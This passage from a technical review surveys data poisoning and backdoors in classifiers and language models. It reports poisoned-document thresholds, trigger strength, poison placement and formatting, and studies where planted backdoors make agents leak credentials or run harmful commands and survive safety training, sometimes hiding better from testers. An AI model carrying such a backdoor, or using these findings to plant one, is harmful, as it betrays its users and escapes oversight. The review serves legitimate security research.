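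They prove that this quantity determines whether a backdoor is possible. If the capacity is at least one for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, some trigger works, given enough poisoned examples. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their definition of success. If the capacity is k, k different backdoors are possible at once.

Two linear classifiers illustrate the difference. In the first, each input has d features, but ordinary data vary in only s directions. The classifier has a capacity of at least d − s, because its weights along the unused directions can take any value without changing its answer for an ordinary input. If d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen trigger will probably work, so the attacker need not know which directions are unused. In the second, the boundary has to pass through a fixed point, and ordinary data fill the whole region of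 possible inputs. Any turn of the boundary changes the answer for some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero. The two classifiers are equally simple, but only the first can learn a hidden rule without changing its answers for ordinary inputs.

The theorem also supports the view that numbers matter more than shares. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

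where ε is the failure rate that the attacker accepts for the backdoor, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data is absent from the expression, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. For a linear classifier, however, V is about the number of features, so with a million features the guarantee calls for millions of poisoned examples. It is much too loose to explain why five photographs were enough for Chen and colleagues.

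Manoj and Blum's impossibility result applies only when the poisoned classifier must fit both the clean and the poisoned examples without error. A capacity of zero therefore rules out a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean data intact. The theorem does not cover attacks that lower that accuracy, such as those on support vector machines that aimed at general damage.

### Why training keeps rare cases

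Deep networks tend to fit nearly everything in the training set, including the few odd examples that a model with spare capacity could ignore while learning the common patterns. They can reach over 90% training accuracy on the large image collection ImageNet even when its labels are completely random. Traditional statisticians advise against fitting odd examples, which are often mistakes, and usually penalise complexity to prevent it.

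Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting odd examples is necessary for high accuracy on many kinds of data. He defines memorisation by comparing two training runs, one with a given example and one without it. A model has memorised the example's label if it gives that label after the first run and probably would not after the second. For training example i, the amount of memorisation is

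mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i),

where "correct" means matching the label in the training set, even if that label is wrong.

The argument depends on the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a substantial part of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, include common species in ordinary poses but also many unusual combinations of species, angle and lighting. In a training set of n examples, many of these kinds appear only once. Some make up about 1/n of all data, so they will probably appear again, and memorising the single example improves the model's accuracy on the whole kind. Others are so rare that memorising them is useless. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the model has to memorise both or lose accuracy on the useful ones.

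Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten balanced classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples adds about 7 percentage points to its error.

Feldman wrote about accuracy and privacy, but a group of poisoned examples resembles one of his rare kinds because it is small, has a distinctive feature and is labelled consistently. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes from his work that mislabeled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. The parallel is incomplete. Feldman notes that a learner need not memorise a wrong label if the training set contains many similar examples with the right one, and a stop sign with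 a sticker is still very similar to other stop signs. His argument applies to the backdoor only if the model's features separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

Experiments support the general claim. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further evidence from text data, but cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical result extends to more typical datasets.

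If memorisation helps a model, suppressing it to stop backdoors will make the model worse, though perhaps only slightly on easy tasks. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) trained linear and other classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, with 1,500 training images for each pair. They gradually increased the weight of the poisoned examples in the loss and measured how quickly the classifier's loss fell on test images containing the trigger. Classifiers with a strong penalty on complexity learned the backdoor slowly, and in some settings the penalty made the backdoor ineffective while accuracy on clean images remained high.

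This result is consistent with the penalty's effect in the worked illustration. It does not show that a developer could do the same with a model that has to know thousands of rare facts. Feldman's argument predicts a larger loss of accuracy for such a model.

### Linear models have room too

All of this applies to other kinds of model too. Feldman points out that random forests and AdaBoost, two methods that combine many simple models, often do best when they fit the training data perfectly. His argument also covers nearest-neighbour rules and linear classifiers with many features. If excess capacity and memorisation explain backdoors, a large enough linear model should be as easy to poison as a deep network.

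It can be very easy. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, with high probability and with no knowledge of individual training examples. The attacker does need to know the size of the training set, a limit on the size of clean inputs and the settings of the learning algorithm. The poisoned example points in a random direction, which in a space with many features is nearly perpendicular to most clean data. The proof requires its length r to satisfy

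r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of training examples, R is the largest length of a clean input, τ limits how far any clean input lines up with the poisoned direction, and C sets the weight of the training loss relative to the penalty. If the direction is perfectly unused, τ is zero and the required length is just over 1/√C, whatever the amount of clean data. Otherwise it grows with n.

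A very long poisoned example may be impossible when each feature has a fixed range, as image pixels do, and a check for unusually large inputs might catch it. Peinemann and colleagues leave such checks out of their analysis. In their experiments on standard datasets, including spam and images, poisoned examples much shorter than the proof requires achieved a 100% attack success rate.

In the earlier illustration, a stronger trigger needs fewer poisoned examples. If the trigger's feature is ten times as large, each poisoned example moves the weight ten times as far, and each unit of that weight has ten times the effect on a triggered input. The combined effect is a hundred times as great, so one example flips the answer.

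Deep networks may differ from linear models here. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a model that has one trainable nonlinear feature. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and α the strength of the trigger. In the linear model, success depends on πα², because α counts once in training and once at test time. The nonlinear feature responds to the square of the trigger, so α² counts twice and success depends on πα⁴. An attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to succeed against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the nonlinear one.

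The clean accuracy of both models stays the same to first order in the poisoned share π, because a small π moves the boundary so that one class loses about as much accuracy as the other gains. Learning a feature lets the attack work with fewer poisoned examples, but the maximum attack success rate is the same for both models.

The exact theory assumes that the feature has already lined up with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent find the feature, the alignment reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also trained neural networks on artificial data and three image datasets, with features either frozen or learned. The networks that learned their features reached the same attack success rate with a weaker trigger at every share of poisoned data tested.

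An ordinary linear classifier depends on features its designer provides. If a spam filter receives only counts of words from a fixed list, it cannot learn to recognise a trigger that consists of an unusual word order, however many poisoned examples it is trained on, because word order doesn't affect the counts. A random fixed feature helps little, because in many dimensions it is unlikely to align with any particular trigger. A deep network receives the raw text or pixels and can build a detector for the trigger during training, as the traffic sign network did for stickers.

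Chen and colleagues took a face recognition network that others had trained on clean data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer, now a linear classifier on fixed features, on poisoned data. Five poisoned images still planted a backdoor triggered by near-copies of one photograph, with an attack success rate of 100%. For triggers that had to work on any face, the result depended on the pattern. Eleven examples with a random pattern gave a success rate of 99.86%, but it took 1,154 examples with a cartoon pattern to reach 92.70%. In the network trained from scratch, 230 examples with the cartoon pattern had given 95.70%.

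The frozen features apparently responded strongly to the random pattern and weakly to the cartoon. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different architectures, but it fits the theory. Fixed features can provide ample capacity for a backdoor, but the attacker needs a trigger that those features already respond to. An attacker has a wider choice of triggers when the network learns its own features.

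Seddik and Seddik's theory helps to explain why a small share of poisoned documents can succeed, but not why the number needed stays nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found in language models. Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with that finding, but their formulas describe fully trained models and depend on the poisoned share, π. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, adding clean data lowers π, and the attacker needs a stronger trigger to compensate. When the network learns features, the required trigger strength grows more slowly, but it still grows.

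## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The success of an attack on a language model could depend on the poisoned share of its training data or on the absolute number of poisoned documents. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1% of the tokens. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the absolute number matters, collecting more of the web does not make the attack harder, and it gives the attacker more places to publish. The toy calculation with a single weight can give either answer, depending on how training runs, so experiments on language models are needed to settle the question.

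### Seventy-two pretraining runs

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues published what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments until then. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that many tokens, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

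The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. To test the backdoor, they had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

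With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it worked at none. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoning rate in tokens for the largest model was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents (tokens) | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
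| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

All of these are far above the rise of 50 that counted as a success. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, which also appeared the latest, after about three quarters of training. This model had the highest poisoning rate, so one would expect its backdoor to be the strongest if the share of poisoned documents decided the outcome. With 500 documents, the differences almost disappeared, and all four sizes ended with a rise between about 355 and 460.

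The timing also fits a threshold in the number of documents. In the two largest models, perplexity started to climb after they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the failed runs with 100 documents may have had slightly too few.

In the main series, larger models were trained on more clean data, which makes the result harder to interpret. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the extra parameters could make up for any weakening of the poison by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to separate the two effects. In the model with 600 million parameters, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents with all three amounts of data. But these runs cover only the two smaller models and a fourfold range of clean data. They don't test a small model trained on far more than 40 tokens per parameter.

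### Language switching, packed batches and clean training

Souly and colleagues also ran tests that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. For 300 training steps, they varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The attack succeeded about equally often on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poisoning rate.

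They also began poisoning Pythia at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. A batch is the group of examples used in one training step. With the learning rate (the size of the steps) held equal, all three versions reached a high attack success rate after four batches that contained only poisoned examples, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no protection.

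Each of those batches held 1,024 examples, so the attack used about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The behaviour and the model were different, but concentrating poison in a few batches also makes it less efficient. When Souly and colleagues raised the share of poison within each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. This fits their hypothesis that the number of successive steps on poisoned data matters, because concentrating the same examples spreads them over fewer steps. Poison from the web would usually be scattered thinly through the training data, so an outside attacker would not lose efficiency in this way.

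The researchers compared three ways of mixing in the poison and tracked the backdoors over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. The backdoors faded slowly, but with no simple pattern across the three methods. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. In the model poisoned near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took several times as much clean training as the one before. That model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so its backdoor became harder to set off by accident as it weakened.

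Clean examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But they designed these examples knowing what the planted behaviour was, and a developer who did not know might not include any examples that opposed it.

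### Number and share in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model was to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. The attack success rate was the share of triggered harmful requests with which it complied, as judged by another language model. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted formula,

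attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the total soon stops mattering. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The requirement grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger training sets.

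Researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Lowering the learning rate had a larger effect than changing the size of the training set. With 1,000 training examples, a sixteenfold reduction in the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed therefore barely depends on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on other choices the developer makes.

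The order of the data matters too. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through Llama's fine-tuning data. When all of it came at the start, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. When all of it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor, but 20 were not. If the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training runs, poison at the end had little effect.

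Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their threshold was much higher. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, trying to make it add a hidden harmful action to its ordinary work when the date reached a chosen year. Each run used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted as successful if the action appeared in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

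Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs on the same mix of data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell in which runs the attack had succeeded.

In these experiments, clean data clearly helped keep the model from taking the harmful action when the trigger was absent. Among successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models took the harmful action in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who supplies too much poison therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary use. This is hardly a constraint on the web, where clean documents vastly outnumber any he could add.

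### Whether larger models learn from fewer examples

If larger models learn planted behaviour more readily, this could help explain why Souly and colleagues found nearly the same threshold at every size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of size during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. In each set, 25 to 100 examples (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

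Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of poison. One taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and another taught it to give hostile answers about Joe Biden. The third planted a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score changed after fine-tuning.

After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the planted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful requests and the political slant, but not for the backdoor (p = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions learned less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor result is also significant, but dropping a family because it goes against the trend is a weak basis for a general claim. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training may have made the larger versions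 more robust, or that its smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's commercial models. Most did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, even when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. The exception was GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models, which learned it to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate.

The study measures how much models of different sizes learn from the same examples, not the smallest number of poisoned examples that would work for each size. It also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, because every training set had the same total number of examples. Its poisoning rates are far higher than an outsider could expect to reach in pretraining data.

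Earlier evidence on model size is mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made the planted error more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in another attack in the same study, meant to make the model's answers worse in general, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

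Theory only partly explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. Under Seddik and Seddik's formulas, if the clean data grow twentyfold while the poison stays the same, the trigger must be about 2.1 times as strong, even in a network that learns its own features. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no weakening of the attack over a roughly twentyfold range of clean data. Either the trigger was stronger than necessary, or the larger models' faster learning compensated for the extra clean data.

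Another simplified analysis, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), finds that the poisoned share matters, and that a larger share can make the model respond more to a weak trigger but less to a strong one. For now, the constancy is an experimental finding over a limited range, and no theory justifies extending it to much larger models.

### Whether 250 documents can corrupt any model

Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the 2025 study with two British institutes, describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. This is a narrower claim than the popular reading that 250 documents can corrupt any language model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not turn the models that wrote gibberish into assistants before testing them. *Compositional Threat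 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any pages into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed. But the two problems are connected, because needing fewer documents can make an implausible campaign feasible. At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, placing 250 documents takes about 186,000 attempts. Placing the 155,000 documents needed for a poisoning rate of 0.1% in the largest model would take more than 100 million.

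For at least one complex behaviour, 250 documents were far too few. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data and tried to make an agent take a harmful action on a user's computer. They tested the models after clean post-training and counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the action. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was zero at all three model sizes, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. In one series of runs with 50,000 documents, the rate reached 21% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but stayed below 1% in the smaller and larger ones. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the difference between sizes. Both the behaviour and the later training differed from those in the gibberish experiments, and either difference could have raised the number of documents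 needed.

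## Whether later clean training removes a planted behaviour

Most people use a language model only after its developer has post-trained it into an assistant or agent. Developers can check their post-training data far more closely than trillions of tokens of web text. If clean post-training reliably erased planted behaviours, an attacker who can only publish web pages would gain little by poisoning the pretraining data.

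### Why clean data might leave a backdoor alone

Clean post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so, like clean examples in pretraining, they don't correct the planted response. Training also changes a weight less when the neuron feeding into it is less active. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) points out that clean inputs do not activate the neurons that encode a backdoor, so the gradients for those neurons are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes them. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) adds that a well-trained model already has a small loss on clean data, so more training on the same task has little effect on any of its weights. Experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fit both explanations. Even after fine-tuning on all the available clean data, the networks' weights stayed in a region where the backdoors still worked. Moving the weights further from their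 starting values weakened the backdoors and preserved performance on clean inputs.

A backdoor can fade when clean training changes weights that it shares with ordinary behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let B be the loss on triggered examples, with the planted response as the desired output, so that a low B means a strong backdoor. Let g_B be the gradient of B, g_C the gradient of the clean loss and η the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent on clean data then gives

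B after the step ≈ B before the step − η (g_B · g_C).

The product g_B · g_C multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If no parameter affects both losses, the product is zero and the backdoor does not change. If the product is negative, the step that improves clean behaviour also weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though clean training never includes the trigger.

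A backdoor can even fade while the trigger's weight stays the same. In the earlier illustration, a triggered input's score was the sum of −3 from the clean evidence and the trigger weight w. If w is 4, the score is 1 and the attacker's class gets a probability of 73%. If clean training then makes the classifier more confident, so that the clean evidence contributes −5, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%.

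How much a backdoor fades should therefore depend on the clean data and on the trigger. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), most triggers still worked after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but some lost most of their effect after fine-tuning on 128,000 examples. Up to 25 passes through the same data did not severely weaken the triggers, which suggests that new examples matter more than repetition.

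### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. The researchers then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so testers who tried a similar phrase were less likely to discover the behaviour.

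The attacker in *Sleeper Agents* has much more access than someone who publishes web pages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether this setup is realistic, because the poisoning happens entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove an established backdoor, but it doesn't show that scattered web pages could establish one.

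Later clean training can greatly weaken a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three coding models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to leak credentials when a trigger appeared. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean programming tasks followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 100 triggered tests in which the model's one continuation contained the harmful command. The rate fell from 100% in all three models to 8%, 20% and 7% after clean fine-tuning, and was 7%, 20% and 8% after reinforcement learning.

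Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect because it mainly changes the probability of actions that the model tries. Without the trigger, the models never produced the harmful command in 100 clean tests each, so training had no chance to penalise it. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the task, the attack's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This was only six more successes in 100 tests, and Zhan and colleagues say they can't explain the increases. The largest model also solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks after the researchers planted the backdoor, down from 33.7%, and a developer would probably have noticed the drop.

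In further comparisons, Zhan and colleagues found that initially stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning better. This may partly explain why some backdoors do not persist as those in *Sleeper Agents* did.

Later training can do much more damage to a backdoor if it teaches the model a second one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a developer who suspects that an 8-billion-parameter agent has a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model not to act on that trigger. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Others survived fully or in part, and sometimes the original trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Training the model not to act on the known trigger then brought the original backdoor's success rate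 below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Because this defence uses triggered examples, the results are weak evidence of how well a backdoor survives ordinary clean training.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied Poison Fountain) ran the first test of whether behaviours planted in pretraining last through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and was scattered at random. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and trained them on clean pairs of better and worse answers. They counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a low bar.

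| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts produced it |
| Repeating a possibly confidential prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted choice |

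Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the gibberish attack if its perplexity exceeded 100. The attack worked about as well when they poisoned 0.01% of tokens instead of 0.1%. At 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, it still had a clear effect after post-training.

The failure to plant compliance with harmful requests contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*. The safety examples in post-training may not explain it. They teach the opposite behaviour, but every coherent example answer also teaches the opposite of gibberish, and the gibberish survived. The trigger still changed the models' responses to harmful requests, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, since they had only 5% of the training that the architecture's developers gave their own models. A more capable model might still learn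 the behaviour from enough poison.

The planted preferences also persisted, even though they had no trigger to hide them from clean training. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They tested each with ten questions kept out of the poison, and counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite.

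### A harmful command after three clean stages

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues extended this work from text to actions. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture, which comes from an open model family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poison. The poison was meant to make the model run a harmful command on the user's computer whenever the trigger appeared.

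Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that write command-line commands. The first was fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them command-line tasks and the rest general instructions and safe answers. The second was preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The learning rate in fine-tuning was a twenty-fifth of the highest rate in pretraining. The first two stages had no penalty on large weights, so nothing in them directly shrank unused weights.

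The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, drawn from a family of file paths that a user's own request might contain. The main measure is again the share of test prompts (here about 1,000) for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the harmful command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their appendix also gives the share of single attempts that contained the command. The table shows both measures after the last stage, averaged over three seeds.

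| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures can differ widely. With the rare string, the largest model wrote the harmful command in 1.8% of attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each of its 32 attempts, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would have produced the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and repeated attempts on the others would rarely help the attacker.

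The results also varied widely between seeds. With the ordinary string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 attempts, while the largest model ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker with the rare string, because the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap and those of the smallest and largest models (0.0% to 3.6% and 3.8% to 20.0%) are only 0.2 percentage points apart.

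Clean fine-tuning made the behaviour more visible. The largest model's 32-attempt rate with the ordinary string averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. According to Hu and colleagues, the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, and fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed it to act on the planted rule.

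Survival also depended on how the researchers had written the poison. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave a final 32-attempt rate of only 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not correct something learned as a fact.

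For comparison, one unpoisoned model of each size went through the same training. None of these models wrote the harmful command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never wrote it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. They scored about the same as the unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

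The controls for the ordinary string are less complete. The test prompts containing it all asked the model to set something up, and no reported control made a similar request with a different kind of path. Comparison with the unpoisoned models shows that the behaviour came from the poison, but the poisoned models may have been reacting partly to the type of request.

At lower poisoning rates the attack became very weak. Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of tokens, using the rare string as the trigger. When given 32 attempts at each prompt with the trigger, the model wrote the harmful command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. It did so in 0.07% of single attempts. With twenty times as many poisoned documents, the 32-attempt rate was lower, at 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to noise because they used only one seed for each poisoning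 rate. The model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents never wrote the command when the trigger was absent. But in the main experiments, poisoned models did so on up to 1.0% of prompts without the trigger, so 1.4% in a single run is weak evidence that 2,500 documents are enough.

### Brand preferences that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues also tested how planted comments would affect a model. They wrote short questions and answers about three pairs of rival companies, favouring one company in each pair. For each experiment they mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data of a model with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, repeating them until they made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

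The preference had no trigger. To measure it, the researchers took 20 new answers for each pair of companies and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice or to the same text with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% scored than clean models of the same size.

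| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all five model sizes by about the same amount, so the difference arose in fine-tuning. At the two lower poisoning rates, the two largest models again kept the least of the shift, 14% to 21%, compared with about 60% in the smallest model. With so few test answers, a shift of one to three points in the largest models may be noise. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked the poison as questions and answers, the two largest models kept effectively none of the shift (0.1 and −0.3 points).

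### Opposite trends with model size

After clean training, larger models showed more of the planted behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiment but kept less of it in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in almost every respect, so the results do not contradict each other.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A harmful command after a trigger | A general preference for a company |
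| Measure | Whether the agent writes the command in any of 32 attempts | Which of two given answers is more probable |
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Clean training afterwards | Instructions, command-line tasks and safe answers, in three stages | Chat and safety examples, in one stage |

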